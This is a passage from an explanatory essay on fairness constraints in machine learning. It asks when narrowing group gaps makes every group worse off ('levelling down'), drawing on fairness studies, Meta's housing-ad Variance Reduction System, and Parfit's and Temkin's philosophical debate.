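In some fields the law restricts group-aware decisions. As Yang and colleagues note, the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. A group-blind model has to treat people with the same features alike, so it can only adjust the threshold for each set of features. Under demographic parity, the size of the adjustment for features x is proportional to

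P(A | x) / P(A) − P(B | x) / P(B)

P(A | x) is the share of people with features x who belong to A, and P(A) is A's share of the whole population. If A is better off, the threshold rises for features more typical of A and falls for features more typical of B. But some people, whom Yang and colleagues call masked candidates, have features typical of the other group. They are why both groups' results can move in the same direction.

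In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group, with four kinds of profile, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%.

| Profile | Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 300 | 300 | Approve |
| 2 | 55% | 300 | 100 | Approve |
| 3 | 40% | 100 | 300 | Reject |
| 4 | 10% | 300 | 300 | Reject |

The lender approves 60% of A and 40% of B. Without using group membership, it can equalize approval rates by rejecting everyone with profile 2 or by approving everyone with profile 3. If it may use group membership, it can also equalize them by rejecting only 200 of the 300 members of A with profile 2.

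| Change | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected additional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Reject profile 2 | 30% | 30% | 40 |
| Approve profile 3 | 70% | 70% | 80 |
| Reject 200 members of A with profile 2 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The most accurate group-blind solution is to reject profile 2, which lowers both groups' approval rates. The 100 members of B with that profile are masked candidates, who lose their loans because their features resemble A's. The group-aware solution adds half as many errors and lowers only A's approval rate, leaving B's at 40%. In this case, B's approval rate falls only because the method is banned from using group membership.

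A small change in the data reverses the result. If applicants with profile 3 had a 47% chance of repaying, approving them would add only 24 errors, fewer than any other group-blind solution, and both groups' approval rates would rise to 70%. The 100 members of A with profile 3 would be the masked candidates, and they would gain from resembling members of B.

In general, changing the decision for a profile is an efficient way to close the gap if its chance of repaying is close to the lender's threshold and it is much more common in one group than in the other. Yang and colleagues prove that each group loses or stays the same if all the most efficient changes are rejections of people who resemble the better-off group, and that neither group loses if they are all approvals of people who resemble the worse-off group. When the most efficient changes include some of each, the result depends on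 the data, and allowing a smaller gap may even turn a group's gain into a loss or its loss into a gain.

Removing group membership from the data does not always make a model group-blind in practice, because other features may reveal it. Wilms and Heitz examined an existing training method that had no access to the protected characteristic in the income data. When they required a smaller gap, the method in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other, although its thresholds were less sharp than the ideal ones.

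### The fairness-accuracy frontier

If both groups can lose under the best available rule, a designer needs to know when that loss is avoidable. Liang and colleagues ask which models someone who cares about each group's error and the gap between them could reasonably choose. One model dominates another if neither group's error nor the gap is larger and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the available models that no other available model dominates.

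Because the gap is a separate objective, this frontier can include models that are worse for everyone. Suppose a hospital has poorer records for group B, must use one rule for all its patients, and can choose from four models.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 8% | 30% | 22 points |
| Best for B | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Narrow | 20% | 28% | 8 points |
| Careless | 22% | 33% | 11 points |

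Narrow makes more errors in both groups than Best for B, but it is on the frontier because no other model has such a small gap. Careless is off the frontier because Narrow is better on all three measures. If the hospital found a model with error rates of 15% and 20%, Narrow would drop off the frontier too.

Whether a model like Narrow can be on the fairness-accuracy frontier depends on its inputs. Here they are group-skewed, meaning that even the model that is best for B makes more errors in B than in A. The ordinary Pareto frontier, which ignores the gap, runs from the model that is best for A to the one that is best for B. With group-skewed inputs, the fairness-accuracy frontier continues past the model that is best for B, through models with higher errors for both groups and ever smaller gaps. Without group-skewed inputs, the two frontiers are identical. Liang and colleagues found that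 one of two healthcare datasets was group-skewed and the other was borderline, so a designer would have to check their own inputs.

A model that can freely use group membership can minimise each group's error separately. Once it has done so, B's error cannot fall any further with the available data, so the only way to narrow a gap in overall error is to raise A's, which is pure levelling down. But the clinic can narrow a gap in false negative rates without raising A's rate, because it can reduce B's missed cases by accepting more false alarms in B.

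Better inputs would reduce B's error without this loss, and removing inputs is usually a poor substitute. Liang and colleagues also consider a regulator who can restrict or blur a model's inputs but lets someone who cares only about accuracy choose the algorithm. If the model is allowed to use group membership, completely excluding any other informative input makes the regulator worse off, no matter how the regulator weighs fairness against accuracy.

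A model is on the frontier if some consistent preference would favour it, and Liang and colleagues do not say which preferences are right. They allow for a preference that accepts losses for everyone in return for more equality, partly because some people hold it. In one experiment they cite, 31% of participants made such choices when dividing payoffs.

### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

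The theory of ideal group-aware models rules out Both Worse, but it assumes that the model uses the true probabilities. A neural network has to learn from examples, and a large one can fit its training examples so closely that no gap between groups remains in them for a fairness constraint to reduce. Zietlow and colleagues explain this by splitting each group's error into three parts.

- Noise is error that no model could avoid, because the same input can have different labels.
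- Bias is the error that comes from a systematic difference between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one. "Typical" here means across many training sets of the same kind.
- Variance is the additional error that arises because the predictions depend on which examples happened to be in the training set.

With N, B and V for the three parts and suitable weights on noise and variance, the expected gap between two groups is

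|(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the clinic's groups A and B. The formula applies to false negative rates as well as to overall errors.

A simple model, such as one that draws a straight line between two classes, makes many mistakes even on its training data. Most of its error comes from noise and bias, which both show up during training, so a constraint that equalises the groups' training errors will probably narrow the gap for new cases too. Researchers designed many fairness methods for such models.

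Image classifiers are different. Most image datasets keep a single label for each picture, so disagreement between labels disappears and noise is zero by construction. Bias is close to zero too, because a large network can fit almost anything. It can reach zero training error even after someone has assigned the labels at random. That leaves

gap ≈ |V₁ − V₂|

which is a difference in how well the network generalises to new members of each group.

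Suppose the clinic trains such a network on past scans. The network misses no cases in the training data, but among new patients it misses 10% of cases in group A and 30% in group B. A constraint on the gap between the groups' miss rates on the training data is already satisfied, because both rates are 0%. The constraint has no effect on training, and it doesn't indicate which group will do worse on new patients.

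Yet methods that apply such constraints, or that never consult separate data, do report smaller gaps on new images. One explanation is that they make the network worse in general. Suppose that someone replaced half of Start's decisions, chosen at random, with coin tosses. Each group's new false negative rate would be halfway between its old rate and 50%:

A: ½ × 10% + ½ × 50% = 30%

B: ½ × 30% + ½ × 50% = 40%

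The gap falls from 20 points to 10, and the number of missed cases rises from 40 to 70. The group with more correct decisions loses more of them to random errors, so adding such errors narrows the gap without requiring any information about either group.

Developers don't deliberately add coin tosses, but Zietlow and colleagues suggest several ways a fairness method could have a similar effect. A penalty for unfairness may add noise to the training signal, unsuitable artificial images may mislead the network, and stopping training early may leave it less accurate. They offer these as possibilities because the methods are too varied for a single formal analysis. The next section describes their experiments, which test whether results do get worse for all groups.

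Measuring the gap on held-out data, which the network has not trained on, would make the constraint informative. But a developer who then maximised accuracy would still have an incentive to close the gap partly by making A's results worse, because that would preserve the most accuracy. To help B without harming A, the developer has to reduce V₂, the variance in B. Variance usually falls as the training set becomes larger and more diverse, so the most direct remedy is to train on more varied examples from B.

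## What happened to each group when a gap was reduced

An experimenter has to compare each group's results before and after a gap narrows to see who gained and who lost. The better-off group may have lost, as in Middle and Down, or every group may have lost, as in Both Worse. If every group lost, the loss was avoidable, because the developer could have kept the original model. If the worse-off group gained, the better-off group's loss may have been necessary for that gain. To show that it was avoidable, someone has to find another model that helps the worse-off group as much but harms the better-off group less.

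### The toolkits' own examples

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the beginner example code from Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 and plotted each group's rates. Fairlearn's example uses the Adult dataset of American census records to predict who has a high income. It trains decision trees, which classify people by a series of yes-or-no questions. A fairness algorithm then retrains the trees with different penalties for errors until the groups' rates are nearly equal.

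The first of three runs of this code equalised men's and women's selection rates, the second their recall, and the third their true negative rates (the share of negative cases that the model classifies correctly). In each run, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. Men's rate fell in the runs on selection rates and recall, and women's fell in the run on true negative rates.

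The researchers also increased the trees' maximum depth in the example from four questions to ten, so that the models could treat the groups differently. The result may therefore not hold for simpler models. A shallow tree may be unable to predict a person's sex from the other data, and in the theory of group-blind models, both groups' rates can move in the same direction.

Some of the code samples in AI Fairness 360 did not improve fairness even on the training data. Mittelstadt and colleagues reported results for one that did, reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight so that group and label are no longer statistically related. Reweighing again improved results for women and worsened them for men. It is unclear which dataset they used, because they refer to a German credit dataset in the text and to Adult in the chart's caption.

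In all these runs the groups' rates moved towards each other, as in the change from Start to Middle. The better-off group did worse than before, but Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet tell whether this was levelling down. The toolkits had no option for raising only the worse-off group's rate, so they had nothing to compare the results with.

### Face photographs

Zietlow and colleagues found losses in performance for both men and women. They compared how well neural networks recognised attributes such as glasses, hats and smiles in men and in women, using CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs. They tested seven existing fairness methods, comparing each network that used one with a similar network that didn't. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over 13 attributes.

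| Method | Accuracy, better-off group | Accuracy, worse-off group | Recall, better-off group | Recall, worse-off group | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for some examples | −0.3 | −0.5 | −4.9 | +2.7 | −7.5 |
| Joint prediction of attribute and sex | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Separate outputs for each sex | −0.6 | −0.6 | +3.3 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Training that hides sex from the network | −0.5 | −1.4 | −12.7 | −16.4 | +3.7 |
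| Balanced synthetic images | −0.4 | −0.3 | −3.5 | −0.1 | −3.4 |
| Penalty on the recall gap | 0.0 | −2.3 | −17.8 | −9.0 | −8.8 |
| Blended images (FairMixup) | −3.4 | −5.1 | −33.0 | −28.7 | −4.4 |

Six of the seven methods narrowed the recall gap, but all seven lowered the worse-off group's accuracy. Six also lowered the better-off group's accuracy, though in one case by only 0.04 points. The penalty on the recall gap narrowed it most, from 12.5 points to 3.8, but the worse-off group's recall fell from 61% to 52% and the better-off group's from 74% to 56%. FairMixup lowered recall to below 50% in both groups.

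Using separate outputs raised recall for both groups, and giving some examples extra weight raised it for the worse-off group. Both methods still lowered accuracy, presumably because they produced more false positives. Someone who cares mainly about missed cases might nevertheless prefer the network with separate outputs to the original. The claim that every group lost holds almost without exception for accuracy, but for recall it holds for only five of the seven methods.

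The evidence comes from one dataset, whose labels record each person's sex as other people perceived it. Many of the changes in accuracy are only a few tenths of a point, and Zietlow and colleagues' table of averages gives no margins of error for them. The large falls in recall are much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also reported each network at the point in training where its worst-group accuracy was highest on the evaluation images, which probably makes every network, including the original ones, look somewhat better than it would on new images.

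Zietlow and colleagues attribute the gap to poor generalisation, so more varied training data should help. They tested this with synthetic faces, which an image generator produced by blending a photograph with a few similar ones that had the same attribute. The network can train on such images for every group, or an adaptive version can check after each training step which group has the lowest accuracy on held-out photographs and add images for that group.

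With synthetic images for everyone, accuracy rose from 94.5% to 94.6% in the better-off group and from 90.1% to 90.4% in the worse-off group. But the recall gap widened from 12.5 to 15.1 points, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the method. The wider gap was partly informative, because the worse-off group's recall fell by three points, meaning the network missed more of that group's positive cases.

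In another test, on 32 attributes with 10,000 training photographs, the adaptive version raised worst-group accuracy for 28 attributes and lowered it for two. Zietlow and colleagues also tried a simpler change, applying a standard set of random distortions to the training images, which raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%. Adding synthetic faces as well raised it by only another 0.2 points.

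The largest improvement came when people were divided into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the attribute. Everyone in a group then has the same correct answer, so accuracy among men who wear glasses, for example, is the recall for men. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest of the recall and true negative rates for men and women. The table shows averages over 32 attributes, with 160,000 training photographs.

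| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Recall gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 87.37% | 61.74% | 22.0 points |
| Synthetic images for everyone | 87.27% | 61.84% | 21.9 points |
| Synthetic images for the worst-off group | 85.77% | 68.06% | 12.3 points |

Adding images for the worst-off group raised its accuracy by more than six points and nearly halved the recall gap. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so other groups must have lost something. Zietlow and colleagues accept that this trade-off is real. With only 10,000 photographs, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 62.16% to 64.36%. These experiments show that the existing methods' losses for the worst-off group were avoidable, but not that a developer can always help that group without a loss elsewhere.

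### Losses hidden in smaller groups

A fairness method can narrow the gap between men and women, or between races, while a smaller group, such as Black women, does worse. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) measured how often this happens by comparing four fairness methods with ordinary training across 560 combinations of task, data split and random seed. The tasks used American census survey data to predict people's income, employment, public health insurance and whether they had moved house.

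Tomar looked at cases in which a method narrowed a gap between races or between sexes by at least one percentage point, either in selection rates or in the two error rates that equalised odds compares. Tomar counted such an improvement as a hidden regression if the corresponding gap between race-by-sex groups widened by at least one point, or if accuracy in the worst-off of these groups fell by at least half a point. Of 31,154 apparent improvements, 69.9% were hidden regressions.

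This figure needs a baseline because chance produces many such regressions. In flagged cases where accuracy fell, the worst-off group typically had about 140 people in the test data. In a group that small, one more error lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, which is enough to count as a regression.

To measure the effect of chance, Tomar took pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random seed and treated one model in each pair as if a fairness method had produced it. When that model happened to have a smaller gap by race or sex, the apparent improvement was a hidden regression in 55.0% of cases. The rate for actual fairness methods was about 15 points higher, and one method accounts for most of that difference.

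| Comparison with ordinary training | Apparent improvements | Hidden regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold optimisation | 15,147 | 94.2% |
| Mixing examples from different protected groups | 6,832 | 65.4% |
| Mixing examples from different states and years | 4,829 | 36.2% |
| Reweighing | 4,346 | 29.6% |
| All four methods | 31,154 | 69.9% |
| Another ordinary model (baseline) | 2,714 | 55.0% |

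Threshold optimisation produced almost half of all the apparent improvements, and nearly all of those were hidden regressions. For the other methods combined, 46.9% of apparent improvements were hidden regressions, which is below the baseline, although the rate for mixing examples from different protected groups was above it.

The method sets a separate threshold for each group to meet equalised odds. If the model's scores are informative for one group but not for another, no threshold can give the second group both few missed cases and few false alarms. Because equalised odds requires both groups to have the same rates of missed cases and false alarms, the first group gets worse results than its scores would allow.

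On average, threshold optimisation narrowed the equalised odds gap between race-by-sex groups by 8.7 points but lowered both overall accuracy and the worst-off group's accuracy by 13.3 points. In 81% of its apparent improvements, the worst-off group's accuracy fell while the gap between race-by-sex groups did not widen by one point or more. An auditor who divided people into smaller groups but still looked only at gaps would have missed these losses.

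Accuracy fell partly because threshold optimisation maximised balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate, while the other methods maximised ordinary accuracy. When Tomar used balanced accuracy, the loss was 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group. Hidden regressions then made up 74.6% of the method's improvements, still well above a baseline of 50.2%.

Tomar concludes that the method levels down across the population instead of shifting harm onto one group. The hardest-hit group lost 5.6 points more balanced accuracy than the population as a whole, but the same comparison between ordinary models gave 6.2 points, so the loss does not seem to be concentrated in one group. Tomar also infers that all groups lost similar amounts. That does not follow from these figures, which would be much the same if a small group had gained.

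An accuracy limit would have prevented most of the damage here, because the loss of accuracy was large and widespread. Tomar's audit rule accepts a model only if its accuracy is within one point of ordinary training, and just 1.7% of threshold optimisation's improvements met this limit. Of those 256 cases, 61.7% were hidden regressions (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%). The interval includes the 55.0% baseline, so these models may have been no worse than chance.

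The baseline probably overstates how many regressions chance produces, because changing the random seed also changed which people were in the data. With the same people in every run, the other three methods might no longer fall below the baseline, and the result for threshold optimisation would be stronger. That result also held when Tomar replaced the original models with random forests, which combine many decision trees. In that test, 93.5% of threshold optimisation's improvements came with hidden regressions.

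Reweighing barely lowered accuracy, but it narrowed the race-by-sex gap by only 0.4 points. A developer could have avoided the loss by choosing reweighing, but most of the gap would have remained, which makes it hard to call the loss avoidable.

### Meta's housing ads

In 2022, Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. Even when an advertiser targets everyone, Meta's algorithms may show an ad mostly to one group, for example because they predict that its members are more likely to click. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make each housing ad's audience more representative.

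The settlement compares two shares for each group. One is the group's share of this ad's views, and the other is its share of all ad views over the past 30 days among the people the advertiser targeted. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of all recent ad views − share of this ad's views|

If men and women each account for half of all recent views, but men account for 40% of an ad's views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance by sex of no more than 10%, and 81.0% must have a variance by estimated race of no more than 10%.

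These shares do not depend on the total number of views. If men see the ad 4,000 times and women see it 6,000 times, Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing it 2,000 more times to men or 2,000 fewer times to women. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) warns that Meta could comply by levelling down.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* identifies two other ways to comply without giving more people access to housing ads. The settlement counts views instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfect equality. It also gives an ad with few views the same weight as an ad with many. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, used as a stand-in for housing ads, the 19% with the most views received 79% of all views. Meta could leave ads like these out of its corrections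 and still meet the target for race.

The researchers then tested VRS by buying ads. Meta bans advertisers from running housing ads without the housing label, which switches VRS on, so they used ads for other things and labelled only one copy of each as housing. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad on three audiences, separately for race and sex, which made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, and the audiences had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

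VRS made the audiences more balanced. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. There was less to correct by sex, since the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

But VRS also reduced the number of people who saw an ad by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. VRS raises or lowers an ad's bid in the auction that decides which ad a person sees, and the researchers conclude that advertisers pay for these adjustments. An ad with a fixed budget then reaches fewer people.

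The researchers broke down these losses by group for the hair product ad, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, VRS reduced the number of people the ad reached in both groups. In another, the ad reached far fewer people in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. The evidence that every group lost therefore comes only from one product and a few small campaigns.

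The finding that VRS reduced the variance depends partly on how the researchers estimated the target shares. They could not see Meta's figures for recent ad views, so they used the average audience of the ads with VRS, which made those ads likely to be close to the target. The results for reach and cost do not depend on this estimate, although the two copies of an ad went to different audiences and may have faced different competition.

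To find out whether the loss was avoidable, the researchers tried the simpler method of splitting $20 equally between four ads aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the result with one $20 ad under VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group, and reaching them cost less. VRS was evidently not the best available way to pursue the settlement's aim. However, an equal budget does not guarantee equal views, and the researchers do not present it as a finished solution. They compared it only with VRS, so it may still reach fewer people than an ad with no correction.

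Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) had already predicted levelling down with simulations in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*. One cause is competitive spillover, where other advertisers change the price of reaching a group. If many of them target only women, reaching women costs more, and an advertiser who bids the same amount for everyone reaches mostly men. The platform can correct this by paying more to reach women or, more cheaply, by showing the ad to fewer men.

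*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reprints these simulations. When the platform had to equalise the groups under strong spillovers, men became worse off and women gained nothing, as in Down. Requiring the platform to keep total views constant prevented this but reduced its earnings. The model leaves out much of how real ad auctions work, but unlike any outside test of Meta, it lets researchers know which users would have clicked on an ad they were never shown.

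### What a report has to include

An outside reviewer checks Meta's compliance every four months. For each housing ad with at least 300 views, the reviewer receives the number of views by group and the variance, but not the cost or an estimate of how many views each group would have had without VRS. The reviewer can therefore confirm that the variance is small, but cannot tell whether Meta added views for one group or removed them from another.

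A useful report gives each group's rates before and after the change. For the clinic, these are the false negative and false positive rates in A and B under the old and new models. Leaving out false positives would make a model that flags everyone look perfect. When the number of decisions can change, as with ads, the report should also give the number of people in each group who benefit.

The rates should come from people whose data the developer didn't use to train the model or to choose between versions of it, because a large network can look perfect for both groups on its training data.

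The report also needs margins of error, which are often wide for small groups. If a model misses a share r of n ill people, the standard error of that share is approximately

√(r × (1 − r) / n)

Start misses 10 of A's 100 ill members, so the standard error of its miss rate is three points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%. For B, where it misses 30 of 100, the interval runs from about 21% to 39%. A new model that missed 13 of A's cases instead of 10 might be no worse. If both models screen the same people, the clinic can compare them more precisely by counting the ill patients whom only one model catches.

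These intervals do not account for the randomness of training, which can make a method look harmful or harmless by luck in a single run, so developers should also repeat the training with different seeds. When Tomar reran complete audits with all demographic data available, the recommended fairness method changed in 53.8% of comparisons.

Reports should also cover combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, and state which groups were too small to include. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires published audits of automated hiring tools to include impact ratios for these combinations. But like the demographic parity ratio, impact ratios alone cannot show whether selection rates rose or fell.

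To judge whether a loss was avoidable, a reader also needs each group's rates under the alternatives the developer considered. Suppose the clinic replaces Start with Middle. A reader can see from the rates before and after that ten fewer patients in A were diagnosed and ten more in B. But the report must also list Up for the reader to see that the clinic could have found more of B's cases without missing more of A's, and how many false alarms that would have caused.

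## The objection to equality that benefits nobody, and the replies

If a clinic replaces Start with Down, it misses 20 more of A's patients and finds no more of B's. Almost everyone would call this a bad decision, but philosophers disagree about whether the resulting equality has any value at all, even if the harm far outweighs it. If it does, a gap metric measures one of the things that matter; otherwise, the metric is useful only as a sign that something else may be wrong.

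### The levelling-down objection

Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, gave the levelling-down objection its name. Its target is telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, whatever the effects. According to the objection, these four claims cannot all be true:

1. Equality is good in itself, so a change that creates equality makes things better in at least one respect.
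2. Bringing better-off people down to everyone else's level creates equality.
3. Such a change can happen without benefiting anyone.
4. Nothing is better in any respect if it is better for no one.

Claims 2, 3 and 4 imply that some changes create equality without making things better in any respect. This contradicts claim 1, so anyone who accepts the other three must reject the view that equality is good in itself.

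In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin imagines a world where half the people are blind. Blinding the other half would make everyone equal. Temkin is an egalitarian but would not do this, because he considers equality only one value among several. Critics still find it incredible that blinding people could be good in even one respect. Temkin notes that they had long argued this way before Parfit named the objection.

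Parfit contrasts this with a case in which people are always born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons can transplant an eye from the sighted twin to the blind one. He is inclined to think that a policy of doing so would be justified. The objection does not apply here, because the sighted twin's loss gives the blind twin sight.

Egalitarians might reply that only overall judgements matter. Those Parfit calls moderates believe that levelling down always makes things worse overall, because the losses outweigh the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) later argues that this reply does not answer the objection, because we should reject a moral theory that is wrong about which facts make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are right.

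### Testing the four claims

Many people want equality without accepting claim 1. Parfit calls them deontic egalitarians if they object to inequality because it is unjust, not because it makes the world worse. For example, someone who divides a shared fund may owe each claimant an equal share. The objection does not affect deontic egalitarians, because they can hold that worse-off people have a claim to rise to the level of others but no claim that others should sink to theirs.

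But the deontic view covers fewer cases. Parfit imagines a world before anyone has crossed the Atlantic, in which half the people are at a welfare level of 100 and the other half at 200. Many would think it better if everyone were at 140, although the average would be lower. Telic egalitarians can agree, but deontic egalitarians cannot, because nobody has treated anyone unjustly. The case strongly supports claim 1 because neither half knows that the other exists, so the inequality cannot cause envy or oppression.

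Claim 2 depends on what egalitarians want to equalise, which is usually how well people's lives go as a whole. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, points out that equalising a classifier's results can make lives less equal. If group A is poorer and less healthy than group B, closing the gap in miss rates by missing more of A's cancers widens the gap in how well their lives go. A gap metric improves whether closing the gap in miss rates makes lives more equal or less equal.

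Claim 3 is often false in practice, because inequality can damage relations between people. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe egalitarians who object to inequality when it stops people living as equal citizens, for instance by making some servile and others arrogant. If levelling down improved those relations, it would benefit someone. Parfit sets such effects aside to isolate the inequality itself. I would benefit from becoming as rich as a stranger I have never heard of, but not from the stranger becoming as poor as I am.

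Most of the debate concerns claim 4, which Temkin calls the Slogan and Parfit the Person-affecting Claim. Temkin believes much of the objection's force comes from this claim and offers several counterexamples to it. In one, a generation can have children now and use up its natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. The choice determines which children are born. If the parents use up the resources, their children have worse lives than the children they would have had by waiting, but those other children never exist. Using up the resources is therefore worse for no one, yet most people think it is the worse choice. A defender of the Slogan could restrict it to choices that do not affect who is born.

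That restriction would not help with another of Temkin's examples, in which mass murderers have better afterlives than saints, although nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been. If this is bad in any way, the Slogan is false. Parfit thinks the comparison with the saints is too close to the point in dispute, so he asks instead whether it would have been better if Hitler had secretly suffered for his crimes. He does not think so, but only because deserving to suffer would require a kind of free will that nobody has. The fact that the suffering would have been no better for Hitler would not be enough to justify that answer.

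Temkin also argues that the Slogan needs a theory of what is good for people, and that no plausible theory makes it effective against equality. If only conscious experiences are good or bad for a person, the Slogan implies that nothing else can make an outcome better or worse, and it is hard to see why that would be true. If other things can also be good for people, they might include justice or equality. An egalitarian could then say that inequality is always bad for someone, so the Slogan would not count against equality.

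*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the Slogan against Temkin by arguing that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights can all be good for people, while equality of outcome cannot. The Slogan can therefore exclude equality without excluding the others. The hardest case for this defence is desert, on which the example of the saints depends. The objection also relies on the idea that one thing can be better than another "in a respect", and Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, asks the objection's supporters to explain what they mean by this.

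The Slogan is too doubtful to refute telic egalitarianism, but the objection may not need it. Parfit thought the Slogan had less force than the objection itself and could not strengthen it. Someone can find it unbelievable that blinding people would do any good, without deriving this from a general principle. Parfit concluded that the objection had great force but was not decisive. Temkin accepts that equality through levelling down is good in one respect.

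A clinic can choose between Start and Down without settling this dispute. Parfit's moderates and Temkin accept that equality can have value but still reject changes that do much more harm than good. Preferring Down requires giving equality enough weight to justify 20 missed diagnoses, or giving those diagnoses no weight.

### What five views would measure

The table shows how people holding five different views of fair distribution would choose between some of the six screening models, judging by the groups' miss rates and assuming equal false alarms. The sufficientarian considers a miss rate of 25% or less good enough.

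| View | What counts | Start or Down? | Start or Wide? | Up or Middle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | The gap | Down | Start | Tie |
| Moderate pluralist egalitarian | The gap and each group's results | Start | Wide | Up |
| Prioritarian | Each group's results, with more weight on the worse-off | Start | Wide | Up |
| Sufficientarian | Whether each group's results are good enough | Start | Wide | Tie |
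| Maximin | The worst-off group's results | Tie | Wide | Up |

Strict egalitarians, whom Parfit calls pure egalitarians, value only equality. Of the five, only they could be satisfied with a gap metric. Their best argument is that nobody deserves a higher chance of a wrong diagnosis than anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote Kuppler and others, who find no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need more prediction errors and doubt that anyone could justify distributing them unequally.

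Parfit's remark about natural talents answers this argument. People who have done nothing to earn an advantage may have no right to keep it when someone else could benefit, but it does not follow that they should lose it when nobody could benefit. Group A's patients do not deserve better screening than group B's, but that gives the clinic no reason to miss more cancers in group A.

Pluralist egalitarians value both equality and welfare, so they can explain why Up is better than Both Worse, which strict egalitarians cannot. They can also explain why the remaining gap in Wide is regrettable. Parfit compares three societies. In the first, everyone has a welfare level of 150. In the second, half the people are at 199 and half at 200. In the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. Most pluralists would rank the second society first, because people are much better off and almost equal. They would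 rank the third last, because its average is only slightly higher than the first's, which does not make up for so much inequality.

Pluralists differ over how much weight equality should have. Strong egalitarians think that inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it harms nobody, so they might prefer Down to Start. Moderates deny this. Critics have called the moderate view trivial, since equality seems to be outweighed whenever it matters. Parfit replies that inequality can increase a lot without harming anyone only if some people gain a lot, so the loss of equality grows with the benefit to those people. Moderates would accept a change from 100 for everyone to 100 for half and 200 for half. They can still reject a change to 70 and 200, although the winners gain more than three times as much as the losers lose. A moderate pluralist scoring classifiers would need a measure that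 includes both the gap and each group's own results, and that never ranks a model higher for harming one group without helping another.

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They care about how badly off people are in absolute terms, not relative to others. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarians therefore see nothing good in levelling down, but they can favour moving everyone in the divided world to 140, because the gains to the poorer half count for more than the larger losses to the richer half.

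Their main difficulty is that they cannot object to inequality as such. Temkin points out that they would welcome huge gains for the best-off as long as these took nothing from others. He also cites Ingmar Persson's argument that prioritarianism, like egalitarianism, is impersonal. If a benefit counts for more because the recipient is badly off, the extra moral value is not an extra benefit to that person. A strict believer in the Slogan may therefore have reason to doubt both views.

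It is not always clear how prioritarianism applies to a classifier, because the view is about people and the rates describe groups. Start and Middle both miss 40 patients. A missed patient in A may be just as badly off as a missed patient in B, so a prioritarian who considers only how each person ends up may have no preference. A prioritarian who considers each ill person's risk of being missed before the test would favour Middle, because it lowers a risk of 30% and raises one of 10%. Middle would also be better if B's patients were generally poorer or sicker than A's.

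Sufficientarians care only about whether people have enough. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) illustrate the best argument for this view with ten people who each need five units of food to survive but have only 40 between them. Equal shares of four units would kill everyone, while unequal shares could save eight people. The view's weakness is that it ignores differences above the threshold. If a clinic replaced Up with Middle, it would miss 20 more patients, ten in each group, but a sufficientarian who considered a 25% miss rate good enough would not object.

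The Rawlsian designer followed maximin, the rule that the worst-off should do as well as possible. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their position in society. Since anyone might turn out to be in group B, they would want a model that served B well. They might also be in A, so they would have no reason to make A's results worse unless this helped B.

The rule itself does not guarantee this. The worst-off group's miss rate is 30% under both Start and Down, so a score based only on that group would rank them equally. Parfit found three incompatible answers to this kind of tie in Rawls's book. Rawls prefers equality in one passage, treats the options as equally good in a diagram, and prefers the option that helps someone and harms no one in another passage. Parfit argued that the last answer fits Rawls's reasoning best. It breaks ties by helping the next worst-off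 group once the worst-off group can do no better.

### The arguments about classifiers

Mittelstadt and colleagues accuse the field of "strict egalitarianism by default", though they do not mean that most researchers consciously hold this view. Researchers measure fairness by the gap alone, so their methods can only target a smaller gap. These methods do not account for welfare because nobody measures it separately for each group.

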